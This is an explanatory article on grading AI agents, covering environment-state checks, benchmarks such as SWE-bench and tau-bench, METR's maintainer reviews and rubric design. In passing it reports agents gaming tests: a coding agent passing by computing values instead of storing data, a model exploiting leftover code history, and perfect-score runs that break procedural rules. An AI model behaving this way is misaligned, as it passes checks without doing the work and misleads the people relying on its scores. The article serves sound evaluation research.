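# Evaluating the quality, usefulness and harm of AI agents' work beyond checks of the environment's state

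## What a state check is and what it can see

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. An ordinary chatbot only replies to messages with text, while an agent can also move files, change code, fill in forms and send email. An agent's environment is the set of files, databases, websites and programs that it can read and change. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats interaction with the environment as the most fundamental difference between agents and chatbots.

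Testing an agent therefore takes more than a list of questions and an answer key. El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the input to such a test includes the task, the available tools and the environment's initial state.

A run is one attempt at a task. The log is the full record of a run: the instructions, the model's messages, its tool calls, their results and the final score. The deliverable is what the agent hands over, such as a report, a code change or a letter. The grader assigns the score and may be a program, a person or another AI model. A grader may examine the log, the deliverable and the altered environment, or only one of them.

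A state check is a program that inspects the environment after the run and returns pass or fail. It inspects the environment because an agent's own account of its work can be false. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says in its last message that the flight is booked, but has succeeded only if the database holds a reservation. State checks remain the usual way to grade agents. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) compares its own benchmark (a fixed collection of test tasks) with eleven others, eight of which verify the final state at least in part.

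### From starting state to verdict

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on ordinary desktop software such as spreadsheets and mail programs, illustrates how a state check works. The test software first restores a virtual machine (a simulated computer) from a saved copy of its complete state, then downloads the files the task needs and opens the right windows. The agent receives its instruction and works with mouse and keyboard until it declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps. The test software then prepares the result for inspection, for instance by saving an open file to disk. It copies the relevant files or settings out of the machine and passes them to a script written for that task, which returns the score. OSWorld's scripts can give partial credit, but most state checks return only pass or fail.

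The reset at the beginning matters because data left over from earlier runs can affect the result. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes left by earlier runs. MultiVerse, which simulates 35 services such as Gmail and Stripe, gives every task its own starting database, and its tool calls are deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same final state.

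To get a target state for the comparison, evaluators commonly write out one correct sequence of tool calls, run it on a copy of the starting database and store the result. A run succeeds if it ends in a state equivalent to the stored one, a rule that *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls final-state evaluation. The agent doesn't have to follow the reference sequence, so it can still pass if it looks up the order twice or checks the payment before the address.

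Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, put the idea in symbols for a simulated bank's customer service. The state *s* of the test is a pair, (*s*_db, *s*_history): the contents of the bank's database, and the record of the conversation between agent and customer. Success depends on the first member of the pair. Writing *s*\*_db for the target, a pass-or-fail version of the rule is:

score = 1 if *s*_db = *s*\*_db at the end of the run, and 0 otherwise.

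The rule does not score the conversation, so two runs that leave identical databases get the same score even if one agent explained everything clearly and the other left the customer confused. The rule also relies on the expected final state being correct under the bank's policies. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the policy for that card requires cancellation, so a correct run ends with a cancelled card. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked the expected final state of each one.

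### Databases, code and web pages

The best-known database check is in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). A language model plays a customer, for example one who wants to return something to a shop, and the agent has to help while following the shop's rules. Afterwards, a program compares the database with a stored goal state. The agent passes only if the two are identical and its replies contain certain strings, such as a figure the customer asked for. Yao and colleagues cautioned that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for success.

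Evaluators differ over how much of the database to compare. Anthropic's guide includes an invented refund task whose state check covers only two fields. The support ticket's status must be "resolved" and the refund's must be "processed". *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), a test of phone assistants, compares the entire change in the database between start and finish with a stored target change, so it rejects any run that makes a destructive or unrelated write. The two-field check can miss a side effect, meaning a change the agent makes that the task did not call for. This can cause a false pass, where the grader accepts work it should reject. Requiring an identical database catches such changes, but if a task has more than one acceptable outcome, it can cause a false fail, where the grader rejects work it should accept. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin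 and colleagues, 2025) addresses both errors in a checklist. Under it, the target should include every state a successful run could reach, and the check should cover irrelevant parts of the state as well as relevant ones.

Tests on finished code are also state checks, because the code is the part of the environment that the agent changed. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects, each with the change a human programmer made to fix it. The agent gets the code from immediately before the fix, while the tests come from immediately after it, as Epoch AI explains. The agent does not see the tests. The grading program applies the agent's change to the code and then runs two sorts of tests. At least one test checks whether the reported problem is fixed, having failed before the human fix and passed afterwards.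 A median of 51 others check that older functions still work. Every test must pass, so a change that repairs most of the fault, or repairs all of it but breaks one old function, scores the same as no change at all, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains. SWE-bench became a standard benchmark for coding agents, but doubts about it have grown, as two titles from early 2026 show: METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, where a PR is a proposed code change, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

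For work on websites or in documents, the usual check is a short script that finds one item and examines it. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sets 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a discussion forum and other sites. One task is to post a question on the forum about whether a visitor needs a car in New York. The script finds the latest post, confirms that it is in the forum's New York section, and searches its text for the phrase "a car in NYC". It checks nothing else, so a rambling or ungrammatical post in that section would pass if it contained the phrase. Similarly, a script in OSWorld reads the browser's stored data to see whether Amazon's cookies are gone.

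Whether such a script works can depend on when it checks the state and whether the answer is hidden from the agent. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests agents on individual controls of web pages. It counts a setting only once it has taken effect, which for some tasks means after the agent has pressed a button such as Save or Apply. It also keeps the target values out of the page's text and code labels, where an agent could read them.

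### Why evaluators rely on them

Once written, a state check costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same verdict on the same final state. This matters because an agent's results vary between attempts. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³), and a business whose customers expect reliable service cares about the second number. Measuring it requires running every task several times, and having people grade that many conversations would be slow and expensive. On Shi and colleagues' banking tasks, the best agent completed 25.52% on a single attempt, but no agent exceeded 13.40% when it had to succeed in all four attempts.

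A state check is also unaffected by how confidently the agent writes. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the March 2026 version of τ-bench, scores its banking tasks by whether the agent opened the dispute, froze the card or issued the credit, not by how polished or convincing the conversation sounds. Yao and colleagues saw this as a reason to prefer rules over human judgement, which they regarded as subjective and noisy.

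Another argument for state checks is fairness. Earlier tests often compared an agent's actions with a reference sequence, which penalised agents that found another route. *I-PTC* (2026), a study of different ways for agents to call tools, grades the final answer and, where relevant, the final state. It ignores the reasoning, the code and the order of tool calls so that no way of working has an advantage.

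However, state checks take a lot of work to build. Nine people prepared OSWorld's tasks, which use 134 different evaluation functions. For MultiVerse, about 300 annotators wrote tasks and a team of about 60 checked them. MultiVerse also no longer relies on fixed code alone to grade the agent. In a task where the agent must answer an email, code checks that it sent one reply in the right thread, and AI models judge whether the reply asks for the right thing and whether the agent followed its instructions.

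### Quality, usefulness and harm

Someone who gives an agent a task cares about more than how it changes a database, including three distinct concerns: quality, usefulness and harm. Quality is how well the deliverable meets the standards of people competent in that kind of work. Usefulness is how much better off the user is with the work, after accounting for the effort of checking and repairing it. Harm is damage to the user or others, caused by the deliverable or by the agent's actions while producing it.

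Quality, usefulness and harm can each occur without the other two. Suppose an agent writes an accurate, well-organised analysis of a contract, but it arrives the day after the client has signed. The work is good, but it leaves nobody better or worse off. Another agent writes an ugly script that no professional programmer would approve, but it correctly renames 3,000 files and saves its user an afternoon. The script is useful despite its poor construction, which does no harm because the user will never run it again. A third agent fails to produce the slideshow its user asked for and, while trying, deletes the only copy of the family photographs, so its work is harmful and neither good nor useful.

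Some developers already test along similar lines. Anthropic reports that Descript, which makes video-editing software, evaluates its agent on three criteria: "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well". The match is not exact, because an agent can do what the user asked and still leave them worse off if checking the result takes longer than doing the job by hand.

### Two hundred refunds

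Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle requests from customers whose orders arrived damaged. For each request, the agent must refund the order and write to the customer. An evaluator runs the agent 200 times. Before each run, the test software resets the shop's database so that the customer has paid but has not been refunded. After each run, a state check searches the database for a refund with the correct order number, amount and payment account, and passes the run if it finds one. The agent passes 160 of the 200 runs, or 80%.

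The figure is good evidence that in four runs out of five, the correct refund was in the database when the agent stopped. It is less informative about the failures than it looks, because the check gives the same "fail" to an agent that sent the money to a stranger and to one that couldn't issue a refund because the payment system was down, and told the customer so.

In the 160 runs that passed, the check did not cover the content of the letter. The letter may be clear and courteous, or it may name the wrong product and promise a replacement that the shop does not offer. The check also ended before the customer could have replied, so it could not show whether the customer had to write again to ask when the money would arrive or what the letter meant. It did not test for disclosure of another customer's data either. If the agent opened a second customer's record by mistake and copied a home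 address from it into the letter, the refund would still be correct and the run would still pass.

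## Why state checks miss quality, usefulness and harm

A state check inspects only part of what a run leaves behind and reduces the run to one verdict. Let *r* be a run and *v*(*r*) the part of the final environment that the check inspects. For the refund agent, *v*(*r*) is the set of refunds in the shop's database. The verdict is *c*(*v*(*r*)), where *c* is the rule that turns the inspected part into pass or fail. Two runs with the same *v* therefore get the same verdict, whatever *c* is. If one of them was good work and the other was not, the verdict is wrong for one of them.

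Running the agent 2,000 times instead of 200 would give a more precise estimate of how often it leaves the right refund in the database, but no information about the letters. An evaluator can tell two runs apart only by inspecting something that differs between them.

Some of this loss is deliberate. An agent that looks up an order twice before refunding it should get the same verdict as one that looks it up once. The loss is a problem when the check ignores a difference that matters to the customer or the shop. For example, τ-bench includes airline requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct final state for these is an unchanged database, so a polite explanation of the fare rules and silence both pass. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent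 built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) divides an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating. Only writing changes the database. An agent that opens a record it has no right to see, or tells a customer something false, can leave the database exactly as a careful agent would.

Such differences are common among runs with perfect scores. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and found that the agent broke at least one rule of procedure in 48 of them (83%). This figure doesn't measure how many customers were worse off, and many of the breaches look slight. A frequent one was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. In another, the agent correctly added $248 and $259 in its own text, when the rules required it to use a calculator tool.

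A state check that can't establish the quality of an agent's work may still predict it. An agent that gets the refund right may also tend to write good letters, in which case the pass rate would be a fair guide to the letters without anyone reading them. Whether the pass rate predicts quality depends on the kind of work, and evaluators can only find out by checking the state and grading the quality of the work on the same runs.

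### Three causes, and what a better check can repair

Some requirements are missing from a check because nobody wrote them down. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells a case from Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, and the new version passed its tests. But it had stopped storing data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each one when it was requested. Stoica and his colleagues describe two gaps behind such a result. A requirement gap arises when the written specification leaves out something that people want, in this case that the database keep the data its users enter. A model gap arises when a test assumes conditions that don't hold in actual use, where values need not follow a pattern.

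A test that stores random values and reads them back would catch this fault, but someone had to notice the fault before anyone could think of the test. People can't list requirements that haven't occurred to them, so they fix such omissions one at a time, usually after an agent has exposed each one.

Other requirements are written down, but deciding whether the work meets them takes judgement. A shop can instruct its agent to write a clear and courteous letter. A script can confirm that the letter names the right amount and runs to fewer than 200 words, but a letter that meets both conditions can still confuse the customer. Adding more conditions of this kind would not enable the script to judge clarity. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks, compares the final database with a target in every case. In 30 cases it adds a written yes-or-no criterion for the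 agent's reply, because the database alone cannot show, for instance, whether the agent disclosed a hotel's confidential classification. In those cases, a run must satisfy both the comparison and the criterion.

The remaining cause is that the agent's actions have effects outside the part of the environment that the check inspects. A better check helps most with this cause. The evaluator can compare the entire database instead of two fields, or list changes that must not occur. AutomationBench lists such changes for simulated business applications, according to *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional work. Reading a forbidden file changes nothing in the database, but the test software can record every file the agent opens. *GroundEval* (2026) applies fixed rules to such records, without an AI model as judge, to test whether an agent was allowed to see the information it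 used. This is not purely a state check, because it also examines what the agent did. Some effects lie entirely outside the test environment. For example, a simulated shop has no real customers who might misread a letter and phone about it.

### METR's reviews of code that passed its tests

Open-source software is a good place to measure how well passing a check predicts quality, because each project has maintainers who read proposed changes and decide which ones to merge into the official code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first measured this on a small scale in August 2025. Its *Research Update* covers 18 tasks from two large projects, drawn from METR's trial of whether AI speeds up experienced developers. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the human programmers' tests, and passed those tests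 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points.

METR staff then read 15 of the agent's code changes, looking for five kinds of fault, and found none that a project could merge without further changes. Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other weaknesses such as brittle or long-winded code. One of the four did not implement the main function correctly, even though it had passed the tests.

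In this small sample, changes that failed the tests had documentation and formatting faults at about the same rate as changes that passed, so test results were a poor guide to the rest of the work. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing change up to standard, about a third of the time the original programmer had spent on the whole task. Work that falls short of a project's standard may therefore still be useful to a developer willing to finish it. METR described these times as very rough. Its own staff made the estimates, not the programmers who knew the code, and both projects have stricter standards than much other software.

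For a larger study, published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers with the authority to judge the code, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. SWE-bench Verified includes problems from all three projects. It is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that OpenAI had engineers screen in 2024 for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. The maintainers reviewed 296 code changes that five AI models had written for 95 of those problems. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

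METR tried to make the review resemble the maintainers' ordinary work. It put each change into a private copy of the project as the code had stood when a user reported the problem, and removed stray debugging files the agents had left. The maintainers read the changes on GitHub, where they normally review code, without being told whether a person or a model had written them. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the change was to being fit to merge. They did not have the automatic tools that usually run during a review, but METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents, since they had not been instructed to write any. In its main analysis, METR counted any change that had failed the SWE-bench tests as rejected.

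Maintainers disagree with one another and with their own past decisions, so a rejection does not prove that the work is bad. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted about 68% of them.

METR therefore reports each agent's acceptance rate as a share of the human rate of 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's changes, the adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68 = 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human changes pass the tests.

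Dividing in this way assumes that maintainers accept 68% of the changes worth merging and none of the others. If half of an agent's changes were worth merging, 34% would then be accepted (0.5 × 68%). If maintainers sometimes accept poor changes, the adjusted score overstates how often the agent's work deserves merging. The baseline is also uncertain because it rests on only 47 changes. Given sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and the same 34% would then be adjusted to between 62% and 42%. METR's published margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

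Noise in the maintainers' decisions does not fully explain the gap. After adjustment for that noise, scores from the tests were on average 24.2 points higher than scores from the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for the noise. The adjusted gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed for pytest and one for Sphinx, so the differences between projects may be differences between reviewers.

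A maintainer might reject nearly finished work over a minor problem. To account for this, METR also counted a change as successful if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being ready to merge, a standard that about 85% of the human-written changes met. The agents' scores were still only about half as high as their test scores.

The tests missed functional faults as well as poor style. Maintainers rejected some changes because they did not fix the reported problem or had bugs in their main function, and others because they fixed the problem but broke something elsewhere in the project. Tests exist to catch these faults, and more thorough tests would have caught more of them. Most of the other rejections were for code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. A program can enforce some conventions, like formatting, but deciding whether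 code is needlessly hard to follow takes judgement.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes varied by model. They accepted far more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also found more basic functional faults among its changes that had passed the tests. The share of changes that both passed the tests and satisfied the maintainers barely rose with Claude 4 Opus. Many of its changes had moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, which counts fully towards the test score but hardly affects the acceptance rate. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models.

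Whether the gap is growing is much less certain. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When METR kept only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference. For scikit-learn alone, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores. METR treats the overall trend as weak evidence that the gap is growing.

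METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it was about 50 minutes when the tests judged success and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. Both numbers are rough because SWE-bench problems do not vary much in length, but they show how much a forecast of AI progress can depend on the choice of grader.

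The agents may still be capable of work that maintainers would accept. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to revise, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the faults. The study covers only part of one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and its newest model dates from September 2025. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which were already in their projects. The study's finding concerns how people interpret scores. A pass rate of 60% does not mean that an agent can resolve 60% of a project's problems to the maintainers' satisfaction.

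### Correct work that fails

A check can also reject good work by demanding something that doesn't matter or that the agent couldn't have known. METR looked for this in its study by showing the maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests. The maintainers would have accepted a failed change for only one of the 27 problems. METR had not chosen these changes at random, but its main result changed little when corrected using this rate.

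An audit that OpenAI published a month earlier found far more flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six experienced engineers examined each of the 138 problems, out of 500, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description did not mention, and another 5.1% had other faults.

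In one problem, users of pylint, a tool that examines Python code, wanted its diagram-drawing program to take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who made the original fix wrote a new function named `get_annotation`. The tests load that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the description, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check its work. In a problem from the mathematics library sympy, the original programmer fixed three faults at once. The agent is told about only one of them, so it fixes that one and fails the tests for the other two.

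The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full 500. The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems that OpenAI audited. OpenAI left out the problems that o3 solved reliably, and o3's success suggests that their tests accept correct work. This choice of hard problems may also explain most of the contrast with METR's one in 27. Unfair tests are concentrated among the problems that models fail, so they distort scores most when models pass nearly everything else. By early 2026 the best scores had reached 80.9%, and much of what remained unsolved had unfair tests.

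When the answers are public, passing an overly strict test can also be evidence of memory more than of skill. OpenAI found that leading models, including its own, could reproduce some of the original fixes word for word, evidently because the fixes were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One problem's tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

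OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An audit by AI agents under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks out of 731, and a separate review by engineers counted 249. Many had tests that were too strict, but some had tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The best models were already passing 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. Even by the lower count, only 531 tasks are sound, so these models must have passed at least 56 broken ones.

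The checklist by Zhu and colleagues is meant to prevent both kinds of error at the design stage, and it rests on two conditions. An agent should be able to succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, and the check should pass if and only if the agent has succeeded. The empty-response agent violates the first condition because it succeeds at airline tasks without knowing the ticket rules. Tests that accept a faulty code change violate the second. Under the checklist, when a check compares final states, the target should also be complex enough that an agent is unlikely to reach it by a random or trivial change.

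Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven violated the first condition and seven the second. Some errors lowered agents' scores and others raised them. In OSWorld's section on the Chrome browser, 13 of 46 tasks had broken because websites had changed since the scripts were written, and one agent scored 28 points too low as a result. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications, overstated agents' performance. One attack works by making a database pause, and the check looked for the pause command in the database's records without confirming that the database had run it. This fault alone inflated scores by 32.5 points. CVE-Bench's developers used the checklist to find and fix it.

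That is a real improvement. If every SWE-bench test had met both of the checklist's conditions, the tests would have rejected the changes that didn't work and accepted the solution with the differently named function. But they would still have passed a working fix that no maintainer wanted to look after.

### The case for programmatic graders

Many evaluators know all this and still prefer programs to any other grader, and some evidence supports them. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes 40 tasks in which agents had to update calendars, reminders, notes and email on real computers. In a second version of each task, the agent only had to describe the changes it would have made. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.78 out of 100 when it made the changes and 66.71 when it described them, a difference of 6.93 points. For Qwen3.5-Plus, the difference was 4.83 points.

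Testing two models on 40 tasks gave 80 comparisons. In seven of these, the agent failed to carry out the real task properly, and the written version scored an average of 76.57 points higher. In 13 more, a smaller discrepancy between the real and described states accounted for about 14 points. Liang and colleagues ran each model only once per task in their main experiment, so chance may account for part of the overall difference. The cause is still plausible, because an agent can write a faultless calendar entry and then fail to save it, and a grader who reads only the text will give it credit.

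This supports checking the state wherever the task is to change the state. It does not compare state checks with expert reviewers. It also cannot show whether the calendar entries were sensible, because Liang and colleagues included only tasks that an evaluator can grade without subjective judgement.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) show the same preference in a much larger project, *Agents' Last Exam*. They worked with more than 250 experts to turn projects from the experts' professional lives into 1,490 tasks across 55 fields of work. Most tasks use a gate followed by a score. For instructions that guide a cutting machine, the gate might be that the tool never collides with anything. If it does, the score is zero. If it doesn't, a program measures how closely the finished surface matches the expert's version and gives a score between 0 and 1. So a program can grade quality with some precision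 where a profession has agreed on how to measure it.

The tasks can also be hard. In the June 2026 results, the strongest agent earned full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks. On a later leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 38.2%.

Sun and colleagues changed proposed tasks that no program could grade. For example, they would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because nobody could check the result objectively, but would accept an instruction to rebuild an existing game with different software, because a program can make the same moves in both games and compare the maps and characters. They sent a task back for redesign if the only suggested way to grade it was to ask an AI model whether the result looked right. A minority of tasks still need a model, for instance to examine a video clip. In those tasks, the model answers narrow yes-or-no questions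 and ordinary code adds up the answers.

One of the benchmark's developers explains the reasoning in an account published by Snorkel AI, which supports the project. When a question is truly subjective, AI judges agree too little for their scores to be reliable. Grading by program also leaves agents free to choose how they work. In some biology tasks, the agents ignored the three-dimensional brain viewer, read the underlying files directly and rightly passed. Businesses also want dependable grades for agents that will handle their records, and The Information's *How Companies Are Using Old-School Software to Grade AI Agents* reports that some now use conventional software to do the grading.

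The objection about reliability is serious, because a grader's scores are of little use if the same letter gets a 4 on Monday and a 2 on Tuesday. But redesigning the task changes what the score measures. Rebuilding a game takes programming skill and close attention to detail. Designing one also takes ideas about what players will enjoy, which a benchmark with only the rebuilding task doesn't test. Readers can easily forget this omission when the results are summarized as performance in 55 fields of work.

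Sun and colleagues present their benchmark as a measure of how useful agents are in professional work. A pass shows only that the deliverable matches an expert's version closely enough on the points that the program measures. A client would also want to know how long the deliverable takes to check and whether a colleague could take it over, and the program measures neither. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue for rethinking the design of such graders now that people read the scores as a sign that an agent is ready for deployment. Agents' Last Exam is one of their examples.

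The strongest defence of state checks is therefore limited to what a program can measure. A program is the best grader of those things, and evaluators should not hand them to people or models merely because they need people or models for something else. The gate in Agents' Last Exam suggests a sensible way to divide the work. A state check can first inexpensively remove the runs in which the agent did not make the required changes, and slower, more expensive graders can then examine the rest.

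### The refunds with a wider check

Suppose the evaluator of the refund agent replaces the original search with a comparison of the whole database before and after each run, and lists every acceptable set of changes for each request. Ten verdicts change. Five runs that had passed now fail, three because the agent refunded the order twice and two because it also cancelled another order from the same customer. Five runs that had failed now pass. In these, the customer had paid partly with a gift card and the agent correctly returned the money in two parts, but the old check searched only for a single refund of the full amount.

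The score is still 160 out of 200, or 80%, because the false passes and false fails happened to cancel out. Anyone comparing only the totals would think the old check had been accurate. But the 160 passes are now a different set of runs, and in each one the agent made all the right changes to the database and no others. The evaluator still hasn't read the 160 letters, and nobody at the shop has said what a good letter would contain.

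## Deciding what counts as good work

Before anyone can grade the 160 refund letters, someone has to decide what a good letter contains, and people would disagree about that. A customer wants to know when the money will arrive. The shop's manager may prefer to promise no date, because the bank controls it. A lawyer would first check whether the letter reveals other customers' data. If the evaluator doesn't settle whose standard applies, each grader will pick one, and the scores will reflect a mix of standards.

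A sensible default is to judge an agent's work by the standard of whoever would have to accept the same work from a person. For open-source code, that is the maintainer. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from the coding company Cognition, describes a benchmark that the company recruited more than 20 maintainers to build from their own projects. They spent more than 40 hours on each task and defined what makes a change fit to merge. In METR's study, maintainers read every change and gave a verdict, whereas FrontierCode's maintainers wrote their standard down beforehand as a rubric, a list of criteria that are usually weighted, so that graders can apply it to any number of changes. The criteria cover whether the fix works, how well the agent tested it, whether the change stays within the task, and whether it follows the project's style and conventions. Hidden tests also check the code.

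Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026, is still built around whether a maintainer would merge the change. A maintainer might object to a high-scoring change for a reason that nobody wrote down. Showing maintainers a sample of graded changes would reveal how often this happens. Outside assessment has been inconclusive so far. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a review of an earlier version, gave the verdict "Not enough info".

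In freelance work, the client decides whether to accept the result. Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, built *UpBench* (2025) from 322 jobs that clients had posted and paid for. Job posts often state conditions for accepting the work, such as a file type, a minimum quantity or a check that email addresses are valid. Expert freelancers wrote a rubric for each job. A client had already accepted a freelancer's work on each job, so a person could evidently do it well enough. But the expert may have asked for more than the client did, or missed something the client cared about. Grading the accepted work with the same rubric would show whether the expert had asked for too much.

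### Which work to test

The choice of tasks matters as much as the standard. Upwork used only 322 fixed-price jobs, each with a single milestone and a clearly defined scope. It left out open-ended and complex work because agents had no reasonable chance of completing it. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* points out that Upwork describes the excluded work as the vast majority of what people do on its platform. A score on the 322 jobs is therefore a poor guide to how agents would perform on the excluded work.

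*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 tasks built from duties that workers would like to hand over to AI. Li, Feng and colleagues started from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted AI to take over each duty in their occupation. From the occupations that averaged above 3, they picked 35 with high total wages, so economic value also influenced the selection.

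Reporters in the survey wanted help checking facts against source material. Li and colleagues contrast this with the reporter's task in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of economically valuable work, where the agent edits a story from sources that someone has already assembled. In the reporter's task on the *JobBench* website, the agent investigates lead in drinking water around Hartford, Connecticut. It has to notice that the state's figures stop in 2019 and that a stricter federal limit, adopted in 2024, is not yet enforceable. It also has to deliver a pitch for the story, a data workbook and a log of at least 15 checked sources.

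Choosing tasks this way makes it more likely that good work would be useful to someone, but it doesn't determine what counts as good work. A reporter who gladly hands over fact-checking is still responsible for any errors, and may want a stricter standard for that task than for one they enjoy.

### Verdicts, comparisons and lists

Graders can apply a standard in three main ways. The simplest is a holistic verdict, a single judgement of the whole deliverable. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, tried to get AI agents to do parts of his job. He counted a task as done only if he would want to use the result, as he explains in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article for the institute's newsletter from data he supplied, and revised it after two rounds of feedback with about forty comments. The article was readable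 but still had so many small errors that Ho preferred to rewrite it from scratch.

Judging the whole article has the advantage of counting those errors together, since probably none of them alone would have been enough to reject it. But another editor might have kept the draft and corrected it, and the verdict alone doesn't show a developer what to fix. Holistic verdicts suit cases where a responsible person has to make a yes-or-no decision anyway, such as whether to merge a change or pay for a job. Graders can also judge the whole against a reference. In the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether an agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

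In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two pieces of work on the same task and says which is better, or that they tie. This helps when people can recognise better work more easily than they can define it. For example, many people could pick the more elegant of two charts, though few could write down what makes a chart elegant. Pairwise comparison also suits choosing between two versions of an agent. However, it sets no minimum standard. If two letters written for a shop both reveal a stranger's address, the grader may still prefer one of them, so an agent can win every comparison without writing a letter that the shop could send. Comparing the agent's work with a competent person's reduces this problem, provided that the person's work is acceptable.

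A rubric suits work whose requirements people can mostly list in advance. It is especially useful when several graders must apply the same standard or when the evaluator wants to know which requirement an agent failed. Refund letters are a good fit because there are many of them, they all serve the same purpose, and the shop already knows some of the ways they go wrong.

### Writing criteria that two people read alike

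A rubric is best built from real reasons for rejecting work, because these are more specific than general descriptions of good work. Managers asked to describe a good letter will probably say that it should be clear, professional and helpful. If they look through old letters they refused to send, they will find specific faults, such as giving the wrong amount, blaming the customer for the damage or not mentioning whether to return the broken item. Customers' complaints and follow-up questions reveal faults that the managers missed. METR's maintainers provided this kind of evidence for code by giving their main reason for each rejection.

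Each reason then has to become a criterion that two people would apply in the same way. Li and colleagues required every criterion in JobBench to have four properties:

- A grader can judge it without needing context from elsewhere.
- The answer is yes or no, with no partial credit.
- It refers to something that a grader can verify or recompute.
- It names what to check so precisely that two graders could not reasonably disagree about what they are assessing.

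Researchers found that ambiguity was the key reason AI judges disagreed about the same answer. Human graders have the same trouble. If the criterion is "The tone is professional", one grader might reject a shop's letter to a customer for using an exclamation mark, while another might accept it. "The letter apologises for the damage and does not suggest that the customer caused it" leaves much less room for disagreement, but it is also narrower, because a letter can apologise and still sound cold. A shop that cares about warmth has to accept some disagreement between graders or find another way to judge it.

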